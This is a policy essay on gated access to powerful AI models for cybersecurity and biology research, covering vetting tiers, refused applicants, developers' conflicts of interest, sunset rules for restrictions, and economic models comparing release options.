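| Login rules for individuals | Phishing-resistant login from December 15, 2026 | Physical security key |
| After a refusal | Apply again after seven days | Try again if the system offers it |

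Anthropic lets individuals use Mythos 5.2, which looks more generous to them. But in the October test described earlier, the safeguards still blocked nearly all the cyber tasks for Defense Access users, so which model a tier offers matters less than which tasks it unblocks.

For Defense Access, an individual shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. Red Team Access requires proof of past work. An established testing firm can cite an accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm needs at least a year of registration, two certified testers, public information about its services, and a recent report, contract or client reference. Anthropic wants evidence it can check independently, and usually won't accept a LinkedIn profile.

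These checks show who applicants are and what they have done, but not what they will do next. An approved employee can turn criminal, or someone can steal the employee's password. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says that its checks won't prevent all misuse. Both companies therefore add login rules and monitoring.

Anthropic requires most members to let it keep their data, and its staff can review requests that its automated systems flag. It keeps Mythos data for 30 days by default. Some customers with an existing exemption can avoid this, and Anthropic is preparing a version that stores the data in the customer's own cloud. Until that version is available, the retention rule may exclude a team whose logs contain clients' passwords, even if Anthropic approves the team quickly.

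Anthropic aims to decide on applications for Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks, though Red Team decisions have taken longer because of high demand. It sets no target for Specialized Access because it reviews each applicant with the US government.

### What a refused applicant can do

An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists reasons for refusing an applicant. Anthropic may be unable to confirm what the applicant does, or may worry that a government could force the applicant to hand over access. It is also more cautious about companies that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. A refused applicant keeps any lower tier it qualifies for and can apply again with better evidence, but Anthropic decides the new application itself, without independent review.

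OpenAI says its support staff cannot override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. The forum thread *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success* describes a security researcher at a large company who passed the identity check but kept getting a message that the account was ineligible or the identity unverified. Anthropic had approved the same person instantly, and a colleague on the same team got into OpenAI's programme after a few tries. An OpenAI employee replied that the programme "does not support retries or appeals".

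OpenAI now allows some retries. It has also admitted a technical error in its verification process, which led it to remove access from some Blue users and ask them to apply again. It is unclear whether the same error affected the researcher, and one complaint can't show how common such refusals are. But applicants can't correct a mistake if they never learn why they were refused.

Companies have a decent reason to keep their grounds for refusing access secret, since impostors could learn from a detailed explanation how to pass the vetting. A company could still have a second person review a refusal and publish how many refusals it reverses. Bloomfield and colleagues' proposal for dangerous biological data goes further by adding an independent appeal.

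### The biology programmes

OpenAI gives biologists access in several ways. Its ordinary trusted access loosens the safeguards on general models for vetted organisations. *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two further tiers for models built for biology. The Discovery tier covers everyday work such as analysing data and planning experiments, under stricter monitoring. The Research tier covers frontier work, and only a limited set of organisations can use its newest model.

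OpenAI makes the researcher's institution responsible for much of the oversight. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires that the research fit the institution's mission. The institution must also attest that it has a channel for reporting misconduct and a named person who watches for insider threats, and it must report suspected misuse within 24 hours. These duties matter at least as much as checking credentials, because trained scientists are among the people who have tried to misuse Claude.

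Anthropic opened its life-sciences programme later and is building it with the US government. Less is public about its criteria than about those of Anthropic's cyber programme, so it is hard to judge whether the life-sciences programme is easier or harder to enter than OpenAI's.

### Who is left out

Volunteer maintainers can apply to both cyber programmes, but they need a paid plan, and OpenAI also requires them to own a suitable hardware key. These costs are modest for a professional but less so for an unpaid maintainer. According to *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), OpenAI offers selected maintainers of critical projects credits and conditional access to a code-scanning tool. Individuals can't ordinarily join the tiers for writing exploits, even though a maintainer may need a working exploit to tell whether a reported flaw is real.

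A small organisation such as a rural hospital is unlikely to have its own attack team, and Anthropic's Red Team tier requires background checks and controlled devices. The hospital's best option is probably to hire an approved security firm. Anthropic allows this if the firm's own staff run the model and the client sees only the finished work, but the firm needs separate approval for each service it sells.

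Researchers in poorer countries face limits that have little to do with their conduct. OpenAI's Daybreak isn't available in every region. OpenAI first offered its biology model, GPT-Rosalind, only to customers in the United States (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*), then opened it to eligible organisations worldwide about seven weeks later (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI updates GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*). The plan for academic laboratories, which includes free seats, still covers only American universities, so a virology laboratory in Dhaka would have to apply under a business agreement.

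There is little public data on where admitted organisations are based. The 150 or so that joined Project Glasswing in June came from more than 15 countries, so most of the roughly 195 countries probably had none in that group. Anthropic didn't say how many were American. During the June shutdown, American organisations regained Mythos 5 before partners abroad did.

Allied governments can apply too, and Anthropic has a separate route for government attack-testing teams. But a European grid operator that wants the top tier must pass a review in which the US government takes part. Anthropic says it is working with the US government to make more foreign organisations eligible. Until they are, an ally's access to the strongest tools for testing its own infrastructure depends partly on its relations with the United States.

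### What the developer gains

A company that runs an admission programme also sells the product. Commey represents a private laboratory as maximising

π − χJ

where π is its profit, J is the harm that follows from its release policy, and χ is the share of that harm the laboratory itself bears.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the company bears 10% of any harm (χ = 10%). If opening a model to everyone would cost the company $100 million in revenue but prevent $200 million of harm by helping defenders, the company counts only $20 million of that harm and keeps the restriction. If publishing a model's weights would bring in $100 million of new business but cause $600 million of harm, the company counts only $60 million of the harm and publishes. It would have to bear more than half of the harm to change the first decision, and more than about a sixth to change the second.

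Making companies pay for damage could discourage harmful releases more easily than harmful restrictions. Victims of an attack may be able to trace it to a published model, but hardly anyone can prove that a restricted model would have found the flaw in time to prevent the attack. A liability rule that covers only harm from released models would therefore push companies towards withholding them.

Biology adds a more direct conflict of interest. Reuters' *Anthropic Quietly Sets Up Biology Lab As It Ramps AI Drug Program* (2026) reports that Anthropic has its own laboratory and is expanding its drug work. A drug start-up that wants Mythos 5.2 must ask permission from a possible competitor, which will also keep the start-up's prompts for 30 days by default. This doesn't show that Anthropic has ever turned away a rival, and Anthropic has an obvious interest in selling to drug companies. OpenAI's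 biology terms let it suspend access without a refund, at its sole discretion, to protect its services "or its business", which covers much more than safety.

Admission is also valuable to customers. Elisity, which sells software for dividing networks into isolated zones, advertises that it was the first company in its field to announce its verification by Anthropic. Vendors that can advertise their verification have some reason to want access to stay restricted.

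A company could reduce these conflicts by letting an outside reviewer handle applications from its competitors and by publishing admission figures by country and type of applicant. It could also separate the people who read safety logs from its research teams.

### The worry about concentrated power

*We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (Stimson Center, 2026) argues that gated releases and export controls give a few companies and US agencies too much control over AI. One of its examples is the launch of Fable 5, when Anthropic sent requests that looked like distillation attempts to a weaker model without telling users. Researchers objected, and two days later Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible. A provider that can secretly switch models can also slow down the work of users it chooses without their knowing.

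The article also raises concerns that governments could use safety reviews to punish companies they dislike, and that restrictions draw money and attention away from defence. The Trump administration had proposed cutting $700 million from the federal cybersecurity agency's 2027 budget while tightening control over models.

One reply is that restrictions don't last. The same article predicts that open models will match Mythos within a year, and argues that restricting access is therefore futile. But if so, the power gained by restricting Mythos should also fade within a year. The concern applies only if companies restrict each new model in turn, so that a small group always has the best one. This is roughly what has happened since April, although the group has grown.

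Another reply is that early release also gives power to some people, including criminals who can use a model before hospitals have patched their systems. The Stimson Center accepts that a temporary limit may have been right for Mythos, the first model of its kind, so it disagrees with Anthropic mostly about how long such limits should last and who can challenge them.

### Government involvement and what is voluntary

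The executive order of June 2, 2026 set up the voluntary process for reviewing models before release and told federal agencies to create a clearinghouse to coordinate the work. Ten days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic its licence order, which was mandatory.

When OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request on June 26, it also gave officials the names of the partners it had admitted. OpenAI called this a "short-term step," according to Mayer Brown, while it worked with officials on a repeatable process for future releases. OpenAI was formally free to refuse the request, but a Commerce Department letter had led its main competitor to switch off two models two weeks earlier, so refusing may have looked risky. The limit was temporary, and by November GPT-5.6 Sol was one of OpenAI's ordinary models.

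Later commitments are also voluntary. On September 29 President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The White House said on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. An auditor could usefully check whether a company applies its admission rules evenly, though those deadlines don't determine who gets a model.

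Customers may have no choice about a review that a developer adopted voluntarily. Anthropic, for example, chose to review Specialized Access with the government, but applicants can't skip that review. Published criteria would help both developers and customers. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could list the technical features that concern it in a temporary control category, so that every developer knows where the threshold is.

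### How a restriction outlives its reason

GPT-5.5-Cyber may be a small current example of a restriction that has outlasted most of its benefit. OpenAI opened the model to defenders of critical infrastructure in May 2026. The company had trained it mainly to refuse less, not to be much more capable than the ordinary GPT-5.5. By autumn, anyone with enough hardware could download GLM-5.3 instead, so keeping GPT-5.5-Cyber from new users was probably preventing little misuse. OpenAI still limits it to customers it had already approved, and the restriction will end when the company removes the model from its developer service on February 1, 2027.

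This does little harm because approved users have better models, but nobody seems to have needed to ask whether the original reason for the restriction still applied. Both companies have set dates for stricter login rules but have stated only expectations about wider access. OpenAI, for example, said in May that access should broaden as verification improves.

Officials in the wartime patent programme could impose secrecy more easily than they could lift it. Under a better rule, a restriction would end unless someone made the case for keeping it.

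### A procedure for ending it

Suppose a company launches a hosted model on January 1 and lets only approved users write exploits with it. At launch, the company should record which attackers it is worried about, what they can't yet do, and which protections it expects defenders to finish. It could then set July 1 as the end date, since open models have recently trailed closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tests. It could also agree to end the restriction sooner if a milestone is met, such as maintainers patching 80% of the critical flaws reported by March.

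On July 1 the restriction lapses unless the company publishes a reason to renew it and a new date. Someone who doesn't depend on the product's revenue should approve the renewal. If the restriction lapses, the company should open only hosted access, which it can close again. Publishing the weights can't be reversed, so it needs a separate decision and shouldn't happen automatically on a set date.

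Some events should bring the review forward.

| Event | What to check | Likely response |
|---|---|---|
| A substitute appears | Can the feared attackers run it, and does it do the same task? | Loosen the restriction if both answers are yes |
| Costs fall | Which attackers can now afford the capability? | Loosen it if they include most of the feared attackers |
| Promised protections slip | What is holding up the work? | Pay for the missing work, and extend once with a new date |
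| Someone misuses the capability | Did the attacker use this model or another one? | Close accounts and tighten checks if it was this one |

Delayed protections are the most tempting reason to extend, but money for faster patching would usually achieve more than another six months.

Misuse can be a reason to tighten a restriction or to loosen it, depending on how the attacker got the capability. If an approved user carried out the attack, the company gave access to the wrong people. If the attacker used a downloaded model, the restriction failed to stop the attack and may have slowed the defenders.

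The company can also end a restriction in parts. Anthropic did so with Fable 5.1, which lets the public look for software flaws but not develop exploits for them. A fixed end date makes less sense in biology, because a pathogen without a vaccine is just as dangerous after the date passes. There the company should still set a date for the review, but tie the release to finished work, as Trump and colleagues propose.

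## Comparing the options with numbers

Reviewing a restriction means judging whether delaying attackers is worth delaying everyone else. Commey's welfare model measures both delays on one scale, along with the other drawbacks and benefits of release. Commey chose the inputs for illustration, so the model can't be used to pick a policy for a real AI system. It is more useful for finding which inputs would change the answer.

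### Three groups and four policies

Commey considers three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies, look for a substitute when they can't get the withheld model. Opportunistic attackers mostly don't look for one, but their numbers grow as access gets easier. Defenders are a large mix of organisations and volunteers. In Commey's model, they get extra protection when more of them take part, because each knows software that the others don't.

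The laboratory has four options. Under controlled access, it keeps the weights and decides who may use the model. With a defender-first window, it gives selected defenders the model and publishes the weights later. It can also publish the weights at once, either with built-in safeguards or with hardly any. In the baseline, the safeguards stop 62% of opportunistic misuse and make defenders 13% less effective, but sophisticated adversaries remove them.

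A policy's score is its benefits minus its harm and any irreversible loss, with later years counting for less. Benefits include privacy, competition and local control. Harm depends on the gap between what adversaries and defenders can do, and each widening of the gap does more damage than the last. Opportunistic misuse adds to the harm separately. The irreversible loss is a single deduction for giving up the ability to recall the weights.

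### What release adds for each group

Restriction can favour adversaries because release only adds capability for people who would otherwise still lack it. Suppose adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 2 a year and defenders at 0.5 a year, so the average wait is six months for adversaries and two years for defenders. After a year, 86% of the adversaries have a substitute but only 39% of the defenders do. If the capability is equally useful to both groups, and 1 unit is the full capability, immediate release would have added 0.14 units to the adversaries and 0.61 to the defenders at that point, so the restriction is then mostly depriving defenders.

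In Commey's opposite case, where defenders find substitutes much faster than adversaries, release adds 0.82 to the adversaries and 0.22 to the defenders. The result also depends on how useful the capability is to each side. If the rates are again 2 and 0.5, but the capability is five times as useful for attack as for defence, release adds 0.68 to the adversaries and 0.61 to the defenders.

Opportunistic attackers can reverse the ranking even when release helps defenders more than sophisticated adversaries. If opportunists have almost no way to get a substitute, release gives them nearly a full unit of extra capability. In the 0.14 and 0.61 case, suppose a unit does as much harm in any attacker's hands as it prevents in a defender's. Release then prevents 0.61 units of harm and adds about 1.14, which is 0.14 from sophisticated adversaries and about 1 from opportunists. Release would come out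 ahead only if a unit did less than about half as much harm in opportunists' hands. That is possible, since they are less skilled, but there are many more of them.

This reversal depends on opportunists having almost no substitutes. It is less convincing once a rival publishes comparable weights, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3.

If a hostile state already has an adequate substitute, restricting the model doesn't reduce what that state can do. Commey calculates that the restriction is then worthwhile only if the other misuse and lasting losses it prevents outweigh what defenders and other users give up.

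### Baseline scores and 2,048 other settings

Commey scored the four policies with one set of baseline inputs, then varied 13 inputs together across 2,048 settings and recorded which policy ranked first in each.

| Policy | Baseline score | Settings won, reference ranges | Settings won, wide ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender-first window | −1.067 | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Safeguarded weights | −1.112 | 43.6% | 33.4% |
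| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Minimally restricted weights | −1.955 | 6.8% | 10.6% |

The units have no meaning outside the model, so only the order of the options and the gaps between them matter. The winning window lasts 1.72 years, close to the two-year maximum allowed by Commey, who warns against treating that length as a recommendation. It is also far longer than the roughly five months Mythos Preview's abilities took to spread.

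The baseline ranking depends heavily on an assumption about benefits that have little to do with security. Commey sets these at 0.34 a year for safeguarded weights and 0.08 for controlled access. After discounting, the difference adds up to 0.74 points over time, about twice the lead of safeguarded weights over controlled access. If wider release brought no extra benefits of this kind, controlled access would rank first. So two people who agree about attackers could still choose different policies because they disagree about what a clinic or a small company gains from open weights.

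Across the 2,048 settings, controlled access does much better when there is more opportunistic misuse. It is the best option in 2.5% of settings in the lowest quarter of the misuse range and 38.2% in the highest. Its share depends less on how quickly adversaries find substitutes, falling from 25.3% in the slowest quarter to 12.9% in the fastest. The share for safeguarded weights rises sharply with the productivity of distributed defenders, from 26.8% in the lowest quarter to 60.4% in the highest.

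These percentages are shares of the input combinations Commey chose to try, not probabilities. Safeguarded weights win 43.6% of them, but real cases may cluster in one part of the ranges. Controlled access wins only 7.7% of the settings with narrower ranges and 32.3% with wider ones, although nothing about any real model differs between the two results. Commey also kept some inputs fixed, including the discount rate, and always assumed that benefits rise as access widens.

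The shares shouldn't decide a release, but the pattern behind them is informative. With everything else at the baseline, controlled access does best when opportunistic misuse is severe and adversaries are slow to find substitutes. A defender-first window does best when misuse is fairly high, safeguarded weights when it is moderate, and minimally restricted weights when it is so low that safeguards would prevent little. A reviewer who can roughly estimate how much a model would be misused can use this pattern without trusting any of the scores.

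### When waiting is worth something

Commey's model assumes its inputs are known. In practice, a developer may be able to learn more before deciding, which is itself a reason to delay when the decision can't be reversed.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that publishing a model's weights now would bring benefits of $20 million in the first year and $200 million afterwards. Suppose also that there is a 20% chance the model is dangerous, in which case publishing it, now or later, would cause $500 million of harm. Publishing now is worth $120 million on average, which is $220 million minus 20% of $500 million. If the developer instead waits a year for a test that shows for certain whether the model is dangerous, and publishes only if it is safe, the average is $160 million, which is 80% of $200 million. Waiting is therefore worth $40 million more, even though it gives up the first year's benefits.

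If the developer learns nothing during the year, it faces the same risk as before and has lost $20 million. But if the test never flags a safe model as dangerous, it needs to catch only a third of dangerous models for the wait to break even.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies this reasoning to a whole economy. Industries can switch to a technology that grows faster than the old one but may turn out to have disastrous uses. If a disaster happens, some industries that have switched can't go back. The longer society goes without a disaster, the less likely one is to come, so the best policy is to adopt slowly at first and speed up later.

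In their example, the chance of a disaster is 20%. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to appear, and half of the industries using the technology by then cannot stop using it. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is still coming falls to about 8%. The best adoption path takes about 40 years to reach full adoption if the technology adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, and almost 60 years if it adds 1.8 points.

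In this model, a more capable technology should spread more slowly, but only if the potential damage is large. Greater capability also increases the damage from misuse, and a delay sacrifices relatively little when most of the benefits lie far in the future. If the damage is smaller than what the technology produces, faster growth is a reason to adopt it sooner.

The decades come from the assumed 20-year wait for a disaster to appear, so they aren't a guide to how long a developer should hold back a model. The paper's policy for risks that vary by industry is easier to apply. It would let low-risk industries adopt the technology freely and restrict those with the greatest potential for harm until the danger looks smaller. Anthropic did something similar when it launched Fable 5, blocking most biology requests and leaving other subjects open, though it sorted requests by topic, not industry.

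Acemoglu and Lensman also find that companies adopt the technology too early when other people bear part of the damage. A tax on use can correct this, but a single tax for everyone fails if the most socially harmful uses are the least harmful to the companies.

### When waiting teaches nothing

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about the danger at the same speed however many people use the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, shows that the optimal rate of adoption depends on this assumption. If harms can only be discovered through real use, a developer that waits a year will be just as uncertain at the end of it.

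In a simple example, a technology brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods. There is a 30% chance that it is harmful, in which case it also does damage of 4 in each period. Using it in the first period loses 0.2 on average, but full use also reveals whether it is harmful. If society can then stop using it if it proves harmful, the second period is worth 0.63 on average after a 10% discount, for a total gain of 0.43. If society can't stop, the second period loses another 0.18, for a total loss of 0.38.

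Hosted access lets a developer both learn from how a model is used and stop that use, which is the combination Gans describes. A developer also learns from publishing weights, but can't act on most of what it learns. This is an argument for hosting a model before publishing it, unless the possible harm is so severe that even one incident would be unacceptable.

Waiting is also useless if no possible finding would change the decision, or if nobody uses the time to find anything out.

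In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) allow for learning both from use and from the passage of time. They recommend an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far a company may scale up a technology by each date. The regulator raises the cap when the news is good and leaves it alone when the news is bad. A company that learns something worrying can go slower than the cap. This policy gives the best guaranteed result even if the regulator doesn't know what the company knows or exactly how its interests differ from society's. Of the policies that achieve this, it is the only one the regulator would have no reason to abandon later.

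That supports staged release with limits that change with the evidence. But the model has only one company and one regulator, so no competitor can release the technology while they wait.

Delay can be valuable even when nobody learns anything, because it gives people time to reduce the harm. Koh and Sanguanmoo's model can include this effect by letting a dangerous technology become safe at some rate, which may be lower once the technology is in wide use. *Too fast to adjust* (2026) compares the savings from slower adoption with the gains it postpones, and finds that some slower pace beats instant adoption if the technology's gains are below a threshold. Delaying a release can produce such savings if people use the time to patch software.

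### Growth against catastrophe

For the most extreme risks, the answer also depends on how much people value becoming richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) uses invented numbers to imagine AI that raises living standards by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance each year of killing everyone.

If each doubling of income always adds the same amount to wellbeing, it is best to run the AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer but carries about a one-in-three chance of extinction. Under a common alternative assumption, each doubling adds less than the last and wellbeing has an upper limit. It is then best to stop after 4.5 years, with incomes up by 57% and a 4% risk of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2%, it is best under either assumption not to use the AI at all.

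Better health raises the acceptable risk of extinction much more than extra money. In another version of the model, people face this risk only once, when they adopt the AI. Under the more cautious assumption about wellbeing, Jones finds that they should accept a risk of up to 4.9% for faster growth alone. If the AI also halves the death rate, the limit rises to 29%. Longer lives and extinction risk both concern survival, so extra years keep their value when extra income no longer adds much.

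Jones's model is a poor fit for most decisions about withholding, which concern limited misuse and delays of months. It also leaves out safety research and the option of waiting for the risk to fall. It does suggest that restricting medical research can do more harm than the lost revenue implies. But the same reasoning applies to lives lost in an attack, so a reviewer who counts the patients harmed by a restriction should also count the victims of attacks it might prevent.

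### Nonproliferation and resilience

The main positions in this debate are easier to understand as different estimates of these inputs. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues for nonproliferation out of fear that widely available AI hackers and virologists would make it easier for rogue actors to cause a catastrophe. In Commey's terms, it expects very high harm from people who now lack the capability. It also stresses that patches reach important systems slowly, so giving defenders the same tool may not restore the balance. It considers it implausible that companies can secure their model weights against a superpower, so its case for withholding applies mainly to weaker attackers, who have fewer substitutes.

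The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, instead recommends an overall approach to catastrophic risk based on resilience, meaning defences that help society withstand and recover from harm whatever its source. It also calls reducing uncertainty an important policy goal and argues that drastic measures to control AI could make matters worse.

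In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that the most capable models are at most a few months ahead of publicly available ones. They therefore assume that everyone can quickly find a substitute for a restricted model, so a restriction works only briefly unless governments keep tightening it. They prefer funding bug bounties, helping schools and hospitals find flaws in their own systems, screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. These measures still work when an attacker uses a foreign model or no AI at all.

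The two positions partly overlap. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access might help in the short run and that well-run testing before release could give defenders more time. They also admit that resilience needs money and cooperation from many agencies, and that the US government has a poor record of providing either. If it doesn't provide them, a few extra months of restriction may be the only protection some hospitals get. But if governments rely on restriction alone and training suddenly becomes much cheaper, they will have no other defence.

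Software patches take much less time than vaccines, so resilience seems the better main strategy for cyberattacks, while the case for nonproliferation is stronger in biology. That case is strongest for controls on dangerous samples and unpublished data, which don't depend on every AI developer withholding capabilities.

### A worksheet filled in twice

A hypothetical case shows how people with defensible views can reach opposite decisions. A developer hosts a model that finds and exploits software flaws better than any open model. The developer has to choose between publishing the weights today, with safeguards, and limiting the model to trusted access for another year.

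One sheet assumes that rivals catch up quickly and that trusted access reaches few defenders, so an attacker waits four months on average, at the short end of the British estimate for open models, while a volunteer maintainer without an approved account waits a year. The other assumes that the model is a larger advance than usual, so attackers wait a year, and that the developer admits most defenders within about three months. All the dollar figures are invented.

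| Input | Fast rivals, slow admission | Slow rivals, fast admission |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait for sophisticated attackers | 4 months | 12 months |
| Average wait for opportunists | 12 months | 24 months |
| Average wait for defenders | 12 months | 3 months |
| Value if all defenders had it for the year | $600 million | $600 million |
| Other benefits of open weights | $50 million | $50 million |
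| Harm if all sophisticated attackers had it for the year | $400 million | $400 million |
| Harm if all opportunists had it for the year, after safeguards | $150 million | $300 million |
| Expected loss because nobody can recall the weights | $50 million | $150 million |

Publishing matters only for the part of the year in which a group would otherwise lack the capability. If the group would get the capability on its own at a constant rate of λ per year, that part averages (1 − e^(−λ))/λ. This is 25% of the year for an average wait of three months, 32% for four months, 63% for a year and 79% for two years. Multiplying each group's value or harm by its percentage gives the effect of publishing now.

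| Effect of publishing now | Fast rivals, slow admission | Slow rivals, fast admission |
|---|---|---|
| Protection by defenders | +$380 million | +$150 million |
| Other benefits | +$50 million | +$50 million |
| Harm by sophisticated attackers | −$130 million | −$250 million |
| Harm by opportunists | −$90 million | −$240 million |
| Irreversible loss | −$50 million | −$150 million |
| Total | +$160 million | −$440 million |

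The developer should publish if rivals catch up quickly and admission is slow, and keep the restriction if the reverse is true. Neither set of inputs is unreasonable, and both give equal weight to defence and sophisticated attacks, so the disagreement is mostly about waiting times, casual misuse and permanent losses.

When the inputs on the sheet that favours publication are changed one at a time to the other sheet's values, only the defenders' wait reverses the decision. Cutting it from a year to three months turns the gain of $160 million into a loss of about $70 million. Publication produces a net loss when defenders wait less than about five months on average. On the sheet that favours restriction, no single change makes publication worthwhile.

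The worksheet favors publication in one respect, because it assumes that everyone can use the weights on the first day, which would be wrong for a model as large as Kimi K3. It counts the years after the first only through the irreversible loss, which is probably the hardest number to defend. A reviewer should write the evidence beside each input and mark any guesses.

The developer also controls the defenders' wait more directly than any other input. It can shorten the wait by processing applications faster, admitting volunteers and paying for their access, but it can't slow rivals down. If it shortens the wait in these ways, defenders get most of the protection that publication would have given them, and the developer can still withdraw the model.
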